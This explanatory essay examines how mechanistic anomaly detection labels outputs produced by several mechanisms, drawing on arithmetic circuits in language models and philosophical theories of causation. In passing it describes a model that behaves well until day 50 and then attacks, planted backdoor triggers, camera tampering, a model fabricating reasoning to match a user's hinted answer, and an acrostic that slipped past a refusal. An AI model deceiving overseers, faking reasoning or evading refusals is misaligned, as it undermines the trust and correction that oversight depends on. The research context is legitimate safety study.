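# When several mechanisms produce one output: can a model's answer be labelled "normal" or "anomalous"?

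## What does it mean to ask which mechanism produced an output?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is AI safety research that tries to tell whether a neural network reached an answer by its usual internal process or by an unusual one. A mechanism here is a part of the network's computation that leads from features of the input to an effect on the output. To check a detection method's verdict on a test input, researchers need to know which mechanism produced the output. Benchmarks record the correct verdict as a mechanism label, usually with two values, "normal" and "anomalous".

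For some outputs, it is unclear what the right label would be. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave a small example in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents.) Someone asks a language model whether at least one of two propositions is true, and the model answers yes. Suppose the propositions are "copper conducts electricity" and "Lima is the capital of Peru". The model may answer yes because it believes the one about copper, or because it believes the one about Lima. "Believes" here means that the network carries information marking the proposition as true, and that this information affects the answer.

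Christiano offered the example as an exercise. A researcher collects many cases in which the "yes" comes from one belief, say the one about copper, and a detection method must then distinguish new cases of that kind from cases in which the "yes" comes from the belief about Lima. But a well-informed model believes both. One could call its answer normal, because the copper belief is present, as it was in every collected case, and would have been enough on its own. One could also call it anomalous, because the Lima belief contributes too and a detector that picks it up has found something real. Christiano's example doesn't include a label for this case, which is not rare. If each proposition in a set of questions is true half the time, independently of the other, and the model judges them all correctly, then it answers yes to three quarters of the questions and believes both propositions in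 one quarter, so a third of its "yes" answers have no obvious label.

### How components add up to an answer

A language model's basic operation is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate token, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If "yes" has a logit 4 higher than "no", "yes" is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

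Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and small feed-forward networks, made of neurons, transform the information at a single position. Each component adds its output, a long list of numbers, to a running total, and the last step of the model reads the logits off that total. Leaving aside a rescaling just before the readout, the logit of a token t is

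logit(t) = u_t · e + u_t · o₁ + u_t · o₂ + … + u_t · o_n

where e represents the input token itself, o_i is what component i added, and u_t is the direction in which the model reads off the score for t. Each term is one component's direct contribution. Components also act indirectly, because later layers read the total that earlier layers have written to, so the direct contributions are only part of the story.

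An answer does not reveal its cause because it depends only on the sum of the components' contributions. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 4. The components that deal with copper may have supplied all 4, or those that deal with Lima may have, or each group may have supplied 2. The probabilities are identical in all three cases, so an observer who sees only the output cannot tell them apart. Knowing that the answer is correct does not help either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) starts from the observation that we can often check an output against the truth, but have no principled way to determine whether normal or anomalous mechanisms produced it. Its example is an image classifier that outputs "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained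 the classifier to respond to. Researchers call such a planted response a backdoor and the pattern its trigger.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute internally, describe mechanisms as circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the toy model matters. Real circuits are much messier, and definitions differ somewhat. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) look for the components and connections most important for a task. Heimersheim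 and Nanda describe a circuit as a collection of components responsible for a behaviour, which researchers test for sufficiency, typically without claiming that it is the smallest such collection. Two teams could therefore report different circuits for one behaviour and both be right by this second definition.

### Testing a component

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. In ablation, they switch the component off by setting its activation (the numbers it outputs) to zero or to its average over a dataset, then check whether the answer changes. Zero has no special meaning in the network, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, warns that zero ablation necessarily puts a model into states outside its normal range. If the answer then changes, the component may have been doing the task, or the network may have malfunctioned.

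Patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the one the same component has on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value, and records how far the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" have moved. Repeating this for every component gives a map of where the landmark makes a difference. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a famous building, so whatever handles those facts stays as it was. With D for the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", a common way to report the result is

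effect = (D before patching − D after patching) / D before patching

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch has wiped out the model's preference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turned the procedure into a search. It starts at the output, overwrites each incoming connection with its value from another input, keeps the connections that make a difference, and then does the same for the components they come from. The surviving subgraph is the circuit.

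Patching activations from the altered prompt into the original run (noising) shows which components are necessary to maintain the answer. Patching original activations into the altered run (denoising) shows which are sufficient to restore it. In the Nobel example, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, because replacing any one of them breaks the answer. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone doesn't bring the answer back while the word "Peace" is still missing.

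That toy circuit works like an AND gate, which needs both of its inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an OR gate reverses the pattern. Noising either input changes nothing, because the other still suffices, while denoising either one restores the answer. Christiano's question about two propositions is an OR. If a network computes it that way, a researcher who knocks out just the copper belief or just the Lima belief will still get a "yes". Noising alone would suggest that neither belief matters. Noising and denoising together show that each belief is sufficient and neither is necessary, but they do not single out one belief as the producer of the answer.

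Patching results also depend on the pair of prompts used. When Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", they expect to find the components that deal with the person. Components that establish that the answer should be a country do the same thing on both prompts, so patching does not reveal them, although the answer may depend on them just as much.

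### Flagging outputs that have unusual causes

Ordinary anomaly detection does not require knowing which mechanism produced an output. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu explained the difference with the example of a factory that measures each widget it makes and sets aside those several standard deviations from the average, without knowing in advance what a bad widget looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to a system's reasoning, for cases where what can be measured about its behaviour is not enough.

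Christiano's main example of such a situation is a diamond in a vault. A machine-learning system predicts what the security cameras will show, and the owner wants to choose plans after which the diamond still appears on camera. In the training data, it appears on camera because it is in the vault. The system would predict the same picture for a plan that tampers with the cameras, or for one in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Judged by the prediction alone, these plans look as good as honest protection. But the picture would then stay the same because somebody arranged it, not because light kept reflecting off the same stable object. If the system uses a different internal computation to predict the same picture in the two cases, a detector might catch the difference without anyone having listed the possible kinds of tampering.

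The other main worry is a model that behaves well during training for strategic reasons and stops once it can get away with behaving badly. Xu and Filan discuss an imaginary system that checks the date every day, cooperates before day 50 and attacks from then on. If training ends on day 40, no test of behaviour will show anything wrong. But an explanation of the good behaviour would have to mention that the date check always came out the same way, and that stops being true on day 50. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that when a present-day model fails, developers cannot tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. That is too sweeping if it covers planted backdoors, which Keenan and colleagues detect in several kinds of model, but in those cases the experimenter put the unusual mechanism there.

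Researchers usually set up the problem with a model, a trusted set of inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and untrusted inputs, some of which may trigger something unusual. A detector assigns each untrusted input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Keenan and colleagues compute their score by making many small random changes to the model's weights and recording how the error on each input changes. For a test input, they measure the error against the model's own original answer. If this error rises and falls with the errors on trusted inputs, the test input presumably relies on the same mechanisms. If it varies independently, nothing in the trusted set accounts for the answer, and the detector flags it.

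Mechanistic anomaly detection targets unusual processing in the model, which need not coincide with unusual-looking input. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add is given numbers larger than any in its training data. If it adds them by the same algorithm, there is no anomaly. Conversely, an ordinary-looking input can trigger unusual processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the search for backdoors, which typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input. Anomaly detection makes no assumption about how the odd behaviour arises. As Jenner (2024) stresses in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, it also doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism it flags. In that respect it is less demanding than interpretability.

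Asking which mechanism produced an output requires some notion of what makes two mechanisms different. Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels write in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) that "anomalous mechanisms" has no generally accepted formal definition and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. They say that what counts as an anomaly rests on intuitive judgments, and they hope that a standard collection of example problems will make up for some of the vagueness. Little had changed by 2026, when Mike Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC had mostly deprioritized the method.

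Empirical work can proceed without a definition. Many sciences have made progress by studying clear cases first, and a planted backdoor that forces a wrong answer is a clear case. Intuition fails in mixed cases. In the discussion under the post by Jenner and colleagues, a reader suggested a benchmark built from adversarial prompts, strings of text optimised to make a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. A reply agreed that such a prompt looks like a different reason for the output, but added that when 170 is the right answer, it might be hard to know to what extent the anomalous mechanism is present. This is a version of the copper-and-Lima problem that someone building a test set would encounter in practice.

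### What a two-way label takes for granted

Labelling an output "normal" or "anomalous" assumes that the network has a fixed list of mechanisms, that exactly one of them produces each output, and that some test could show which one. The sections below examine each assumption.

In some fields, the problem comes with a fixed list of mechanisms. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) works with systems whose causal graph specifies which variables depend on which. Each variable X_j normally gets its value from a function f_j of its parents in the graph and some noise. A mechanistic anomaly occurs at X_j when its value is instead drawn from some outside distribution, and a binary variable Z_j indicates whether this happened. The label has an exact meaning because the graph defines the mechanisms. A neural network also has a graph, of neurons and weights, but that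 graph does not determine which groups of neurons make up one mechanism, or how finely to divide them. Filan pressed Xu on this point. If we describe reasoning abstractly enough, a person who learns a new board game is reasoning in the same way as before, but a system that has always been waiting for a chance to seize power is also doing nothing new when it acts.

Even with an agreed list of mechanisms, more than one may be at work on the same input. In an appendix to his 2022 piece, Christiano grants that the explanation of a behaviour need not be a single story, and that a messy model might have a thousand different heuristics (simple rules that each respond to one pattern) for why images stay the same over time. His abstract statement of the problem also allows for several reasons. He takes a number f(x) computed from the model's output, compares its value on a new input with its average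 over the training set, and asks how much of the deviation the normal reasons account for. The answer is an amount, which he handles in the appendix with a conservative score that avoids picking one reason. In the empirical work, Jenner and colleagues instead describe the task as classifying each untrusted input as normal or anomalous.

Either assumption can fail and make a label wrong, and the two failures are easy to confuse. When a copper circuit and a Lima circuit both push towards "yes", two mechanisms are active however we describe them, so the label must be able to name more than one. When a single computation can be divided into parts in two equally good ways, the disagreement is only about how to describe it, so the benchmark has to specify which description it uses.

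The assumption that a test could identify the responsible mechanism can also fail in more than one way. There may be a fact about what produced the output that current tools cannot recover, for instance because a patching experiment used two prompts that do not differ in the relevant respect. Better experiments could fix that. Or the tests may work perfectly and show that each of two mechanisms was sufficient and neither was necessary, in which case further measurement will not identify the single mechanism that the label requires.

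## Which mechanism answers a sum when many small rules contribute?

Given the prompt "226 − 68 =", Llama3-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, answers 158. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside the model for a procedure like the one taught in school, subtracting column by column and borrowing where necessary. They instead found a few thousand neurons. Most of them each respond to one simple pattern in the numbers, and many slightly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Because no single rule selected 158, it is hard to say which mechanism produced it.

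### How the researchers found the rules

The researchers studied Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number in the range they used, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step rather than digit by digit. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to locate the circuit and another 100 to test it, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly.

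They located the circuit by patching activations from unrelated sums, such as "21 + 17 =", into the model's run on "226 − 68 =". Only a few attention heads mattered. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position, where the feed-forward layers do most of the remaining computation. To find where the answer first appears, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the model's internal state at a given layer. The probes succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

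If the circuit is right, it should reproduce the model's behaviour with everything else switched off. Nikankin and colleagues replaced every component outside the circuit with its average activation over all arithmetic prompts, and measured N, the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. They then computed

faithfulness = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none)

where N_full is the value for the intact model and N_none the value with every component averaged out. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The average across the four operations was 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. Since N compares logits, 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of sums right.

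The next step was to go from layers to neurons. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum,

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n

where a_i is how strongly neuron i fires on this input and v_i is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the running total in proportion. Reading the logits off v_i shows which answers the neuron promotes. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. The selection depends on the operation: roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operation are unique to it.

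Many of these neurons showed recognisable patterns when the researchers plotted their activity against the two operands. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder (the result is divisible by 8), to a digit pattern (the tens digit is 5) or to two equal operands. Some respond to only one operand, such as an even first number, and these often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly. "226 − 68 =" fits the rules for results between 150 and 180 and for an even first number, but not the rule for results divisible by 8, since 158 leaves a remainder of 6.

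To classify thousands of neurons, the team automated the comparison. For a rule that covers k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active or contributed most to the right answer, and counted the neuron as an instance of the rule if the rule covered at least 60% of them. This placed 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers) under at least one rule. The other 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operation, respond to patterns that the researchers could not name. The team had no ground truth to check the classification against, so they set the threshold after estimating the false matches by hand. A neuron can also have several labels. For example, one that mainly promotes 250 to 259 as results of additions counts as "result between 240 and 270", as "result between 250 and 300" and as "tens digit is 5".

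Rules that each fit many answers can together single out one. Suppose, as an invented example, that one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for every number ending in 8, and a third for every number from 100 to 159. Only 158 gets all three points, although the first neuron alone would leave 31 numbers tied. Real neurons are less regular and far more numerous, but the principle is the same. Many rules raise 158 a little, along with plenty of wrong answers, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

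### Switching off one rule

If each rule contributes only a little, switching one off should lower accuracy on the sums it applies to without making every answer wrong. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting every neuron under one rule to zero and comparing accuracy on 100 prompts that the rule covers with accuracy on 100 that it does not. Accuracy fell more on the covered prompts, as expected, but the average drop was 29% from an initial 95%, so about two thirds of the answers were still right.

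They give two reasons. One is imperfect recall, meaning that a neuron may fire on most of the prompts its rule covers but not all. A neuron classified under "first number is even" might not fire on 226 − 68, so removing it would not affect that answer. The other reason is that the model uses several unrelated rules on each prompt, so when one is removed, the rest still promote the right answer. If the invented example had a fourth neuron that promotes 155 to 165, 158 would have four points and its closest rivals would have three. 158 would then still lead without the neuron for 150 to 180, but removing the one for numbers ending in 8 would leave 155 to 159 tied.

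These explanations have different consequences for labelling. Where recall is poor, the statement "the rule for even first numbers was at work" is false, even though the prompt fits the rule's definition. A benchmark that labelled prompts by the rule's definition would contain an error, which its makers could correct by recording what the neurons did. Where several rules contribute, the statement is true but incomplete, and recording the neurons will not reduce the list of rules to one. The 29% figure does not distinguish between these cases.

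In a second experiment, the team removed the neurons that best matched all the rules covering each prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The model can often answer correctly without any particular applicable rule, but not without the applicable rules as a group.

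The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the prompts it got wrong had more neurons associated with the rules that applied, but together those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer. With only 50 prompts on each side, this is modest evidence against a label that merely lists which rules apply. Such a list can be longer for a wrong answer than for a right one, and it leaves out how much each rule contributes.

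### Other accounts of how models add

Other researchers have described the same ability quite differently. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, argued that models add by means of periodic features. A Fourier feature with period T places the number n on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so that numbers differing by a multiple of T land in the same place. On the circle with period 10, 158 coincides with 8, 18 and 28, which means that the circle encodes the last digit. The circle with period 2 distinguishes even from odd. Nikankin and colleagues accept the finding but consider it part of a more complex mechanism. They point out that it came from models fine-tuned on arithmetic.

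Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a complete algorithm for addition. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number on a generalised helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line that tracks the number's size. The model adds two numbers by rotating around these circles. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 sits at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the sum, 95. Earlier researchers had proposed this "Clock" algorithm for small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

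In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. As a test, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in activations computed from the helix formula instead of the real ones, and these restored the answer nearly as well. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suspect that the network uses the identity

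cos(a + b) = cos(a) · cos(b) − sin(a) · sin(b)

and they concede that Clock "could be one method of an ensemble", partly because the evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

A third description comes from the AI company Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate the sum at about 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

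These accounts partly describe the same computation at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 also responds to a particular point on the circle with period 10. The path for approximate sizes resembles a group of range rules, and the path for last digits resembles a group of digit-pattern rules.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed the connection at the level of individual neurons. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each with its own period. Within a group, the neurons push towards different points on the circle, and their combined push indicates the right one. Two of the 28 have period 2. Removing just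 these two shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The pair can be correctly described either as heuristics for odd and even results or as a Fourier feature.

Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form a procedure. A rotation works the same way for any two numbers, whereas a collection of memorised rules has gaps wherever a rule fails to fire, and Nikankin and colleagues found such gaps. As evidence for a procedure, Feucht and colleagues found that the same neurons also handle months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. This reuse looks more like a general adding module than memorised rules about sums.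 However, the researchers had to magnify the model's Fourier features tenfold to steer it with them. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work took place, calls the researchers' story "compelling, but incomplete".

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the sums and prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used bare prompts with numbers up to 300, and GPT-J got 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% right. The two teams also concentrated on different stages of the computation. Many of the heuristic neurons sit in late layers and write directly to the logits, so some of them could belong to the read-out stage of a Clock-like procedure. Nobody has shown this, but if true, it would resolve much of the disagreement.

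None of these accounts covers every model. Some models split numbers into digits and write the most significant digit first, before they have worked out the carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models then rely on a heuristic that uses only the next digit of each number to predict a carry. For 445 + 357, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry into the hundreds depends on the units, two places away. The heuristic works fairly well with two numbers and fails with more. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to the strongest current systems, since the 2026 follow-ups examine Llama 3 models, which date from 2024.

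### Labelling a rule or the whole collection

No single rule produced 158, so a benchmark needs a larger unit. It could record the set of rules that were active, group them by period as Feucht and colleagues do, or treat all the rules together as one mechanism called "arithmetic".

Recording exactly which rules were active is the most informative option, but it makes almost every sum a special case. Twenty rules that can each be active or inactive allow more than a million combinations, so a subtraction outside the trusted set will often activate a combination that no trusted example does. If each combination counts as a mechanism, ordinary sums count as anomalous.

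The rule assigned to a neuron also often changes with the format of the question. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same sums as equations, word problems and Python code. They found a compact set of neurons that was important in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a sum in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run repaired more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, while copying those of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. They then classified the shared neurons by rule, separately for each format. Only 30.6% had exactly the same classification in all three, ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. They emphasise that the classifications overlap substantially, and conclude that the neurons keep consistent roles. That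 is a reasonable conclusion about the model, but a label has to match exactly to be marked correct, and by that standard most of these neurons do not keep the same rule across formats.

The answer "the whole bag" avoids both problems. It gives 226 − 68 and 21 + 17 the same label, as most people would want, and it does not depend on how finely anyone divides the rules. An arithmetic mistake also gets this label, which seems right because the model made it with its usual machinery. But the label does not change when an unusual rule contributes alongside the usual ones.

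A user might write "226 − 68 =" and add that they already got 158. Models do pick up such hints. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply cos(23423), which it cannot compute directly, by 5, in a prompt where the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards and wrote 0.8 for the cosine, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new one.

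Suppose that a rule of this kind operates alongside the arithmetic ones. To use invented numbers, if the ordinary rules give 158 a lead of 2 logits over the next candidate and the hint adds 1, the model becomes more confident but would have said 158 anyway. "The whole bag" describes this case tolerably well. But if the ordinary rules leave 158 half a logit behind 157 and the hint adds 1, the hint decides the answer, even though hundreds of ordinary neurons may have supplied most of the total. If answers were labelled by their largest group of contributors, this one would be labelled normal, and a safety test that relied on the label would miss the hint's influence.

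If the benchmark defines the bag as everything that raised the logit of 158, the hint rule becomes a member as soon as it contributes, and no answer could count as anomalous. The benchmark therefore has to fix the bag's members in advance, using ordinary sums. Even then, an unusual rule could go unnoticed among the nearly 300 important neurons per operation that fit no known pattern. Nikankin and colleagues also measured faithfulness on ordinary prompts, so we can't tell from the score of 0.96 what the components outside the circuit do on rare ones.

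Labelling the parts separately can miss an anomaly, because every part can be ordinary when their combination is not. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to comply before it refused. Separate features extracted the letters, and each promoted a part of the output. The model never combined the results into an internal representation of the word, so nothing triggered a refusal before it had written "BOMB". Each part was an ordinary rule for extracting initials, so a benchmark that labelled the parts one at a time would mark them all as normal.

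A fixed list of ordinary rules would at least make "the whole bag" testable. Researchers could switch off everything outside the list while the model answers the prompt with the hint, and check whether it still outputs 158. If the answer changes, the ordinary rules were not enough, subject to the usual doubts about ablation. If the model still outputs 158, the rules were enough, but the hint might have been enough too.

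## What if either of two mechanisms would have given the same answer?

Suppose the ordinary arithmetic rules would have produced 158 without the user's hint, and the hint would have produced 158 without the rules. Philosophers call this overdetermination, in which two or more causes are active and each would have been enough alone. It is easy to confuse with preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and an inactive backup would have produced it otherwise. In both cases the answer can survive when a researcher switches off one mechanism, so a simple ablation does not tell them apart. The distinction matters a good deal for labelling the answer, because in preemption only one mechanism produced it.

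In the standard illustration, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a glass bottle, both with perfect aim. If the stones hit at the same moment, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's stone arrives first, it shatters the bottle before Billy's gets there, and her throw preempts his.

### Without the cause, no effect

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on C if E would happen given C but not without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability researchers take this theory for granted, because ablation and patching are both used to show what the output would have been if a component had behaved differently.

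The test fails when Suzy's and Billy's stones hit the bottle together, because either stone alone would have broken it. The shattering therefore depends on neither throw, although nothing else broke the bottle. The test also fails when Suzy's stone arrives first, because Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Lewis knew that one event can cause another without this kind of dependence, and he extended his account to chains of events in which each depends on the one before. This handles some cases with a backup cause. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) discusses a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot the victim if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots. Once his bullet is in the air and the supervisor has held her fire, the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the trainee. Chains don't help with the stones, because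 Billy's stone is still on its way when Suzy's hits. The extended account can also count too many things as causes. In an example that Mueller credits to Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

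Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more elaborate definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. All three versions describe a situation with variables and equations that determine each variable's value from others. Intervening on a variable means overwriting its value and recomputing everything that depends on it, much as a researcher does when patching a network.

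Under the 2015 version, an event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: the event and the effect both happened.
- AC2: one can freeze some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, change the event, and thereby make the effect disappear.
- AC3: the combination is minimal, so no smaller part of it already meets AC1 and AC2.

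For two stones that hit together, three variables are enough. ST is 1 if Suzy throws, BT is 1 if Billy throws, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters, with

BS = ST or BT

Setting ST to 0 leaves BS at 1, whether or not we hold BT at its actual value of 1. Suzy's throw alone therefore fails AC2, and so does Billy's. Setting both ST and BT to 0 makes BS 0. Since neither throw passes alone, the pair is minimal, and the cause is "Suzy threw and Billy threw". Halpern calls each throw part of a cause. The two earlier versions also let us change the other variables, within limits. If we set BT to 0, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw, so under those versions her throw is a full cause. The same argument makes Billy's throw a full cause too.

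These three variables cannot represent the case in which Suzy's stone arrives first, because the equation would be the same. Halpern and Pearl add SH for "Suzy's stone hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's stone hits the intact bottle":

SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

Suzy and Billy both throw, so SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. To test Suzy's throw, we freeze BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Neither stone hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we instead set BT to 0, the bottle still shatters because SH stays 1, whichever variables we freeze. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause by itself. It isn't part of a joint cause either, because Suzy's throw passes AC2 alone and AC3 therefore rules out the pair. All three versions agree on this case.

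### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Legal scholars have a rival test called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the effect, and if the set would not be sufficient without it. When both stones hit together, the set containing only Suzy's throw is sufficient and the empty set is not, so her throw is a cause even though Billy's was also sufficient. Billy's throw is a cause for the same reason.

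Preemption is harder for the NESS test, because an accurate throw by Billy also seems sufficient. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a 2014 paper on the structural-model approach, objects that the test lacks the definition of "sufficient" it needs. Wright answers with a stricter notion, causal sufficiency, which requires every condition in the relevant causal law to hold. Beckers expresses this with the same kind of equations Halpern and Pearl use, and links direct causes into chains. Suzy's throw leads to her stone's hit, which leads to the shattering, while Billy's chain stops because his stone doesn't hit (BH = 0).

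But in another case, the chains lead to a result that Beckers calls unacceptable. If Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle, her not throwing counts as a cause of the shattering, because it let Billy's stone reach the bottle. To avoid this, Beckers accepts an event as a cause only if its alternative would not have led to the effect along the event's path or part of it.

### Verdicts still in dispute

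The theories differ on contributors that were neither necessary nor sufficient. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. The table gives the verdicts on this case and on the stones, assuming that Julie could have given him nothing.

| Test | Both stones hit together | Suzy's stone hits first | Half dose plus full dose |
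|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's simple test | neither throw | neither throw | Julie |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | each throw | Suzy's throw | Jane and Julie |
| Halpern, 2015 | the two throws jointly | Suzy's throw | Julie |
| NESS | each throw | Suzy's throw | Julie |

Dyrkolbotn thinks leaving Jane out of the cause is a mistake. If she had given 99% of a lethal dose, most people would hesitate to clear her, and there is no obvious percentage at which to draw the line. Her status under the 2015 definition also depends on what Julie could have done instead, which seems irrelevant. If Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane would be part of the cause, even though both women acted exactly as before. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count anything that contributed.

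A hint can resemble Jane's half dose. In an invented case, other parts of the model favour 157 over 158 by 1.5 logits, the arithmetic rules favour 158 by 3.5, and the hint favours 158 by another 1. Together they give 158 a lead of 3. Without the hint, 158 would still lead by 2, but without the rules it would trail by 0.5. The hint is neither necessary nor sufficient for the answer 158, and the theories disagree about whether it is a cause.

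The definitions also disagree about idle backups. In an example from Beckers, a backup C works only while a gate D is open, and the main route A works only while the gate is shut. The gate is shut, so A produces the effect and C does nothing. The 2005 definition still counts C as a cause, because it lets us imagine the gate open, but the NESS test does not count C as a cause. Under the 2015 definition, C is part of a cause unless the model includes a variable for the backup's output. Freezing that variable at its actual value, 0, rules C out, just as freezing BH ruled out Billy's throw.

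Adding variables can change the verdict on overdetermination too. Halpern describes a forest fire for which lightning and an arsonist's match were each sufficient. With variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, his 2015 definition makes the lightning and the match a joint cause. If the model also has a variable for "the match, with no lightning", the lightning becomes the only cause, and the match is no longer part of one. He considers this a feature, since the choice of variables expresses what we care about. For mechanism labels it is a risk, because a modelling choice can make a tie look like a clear result.

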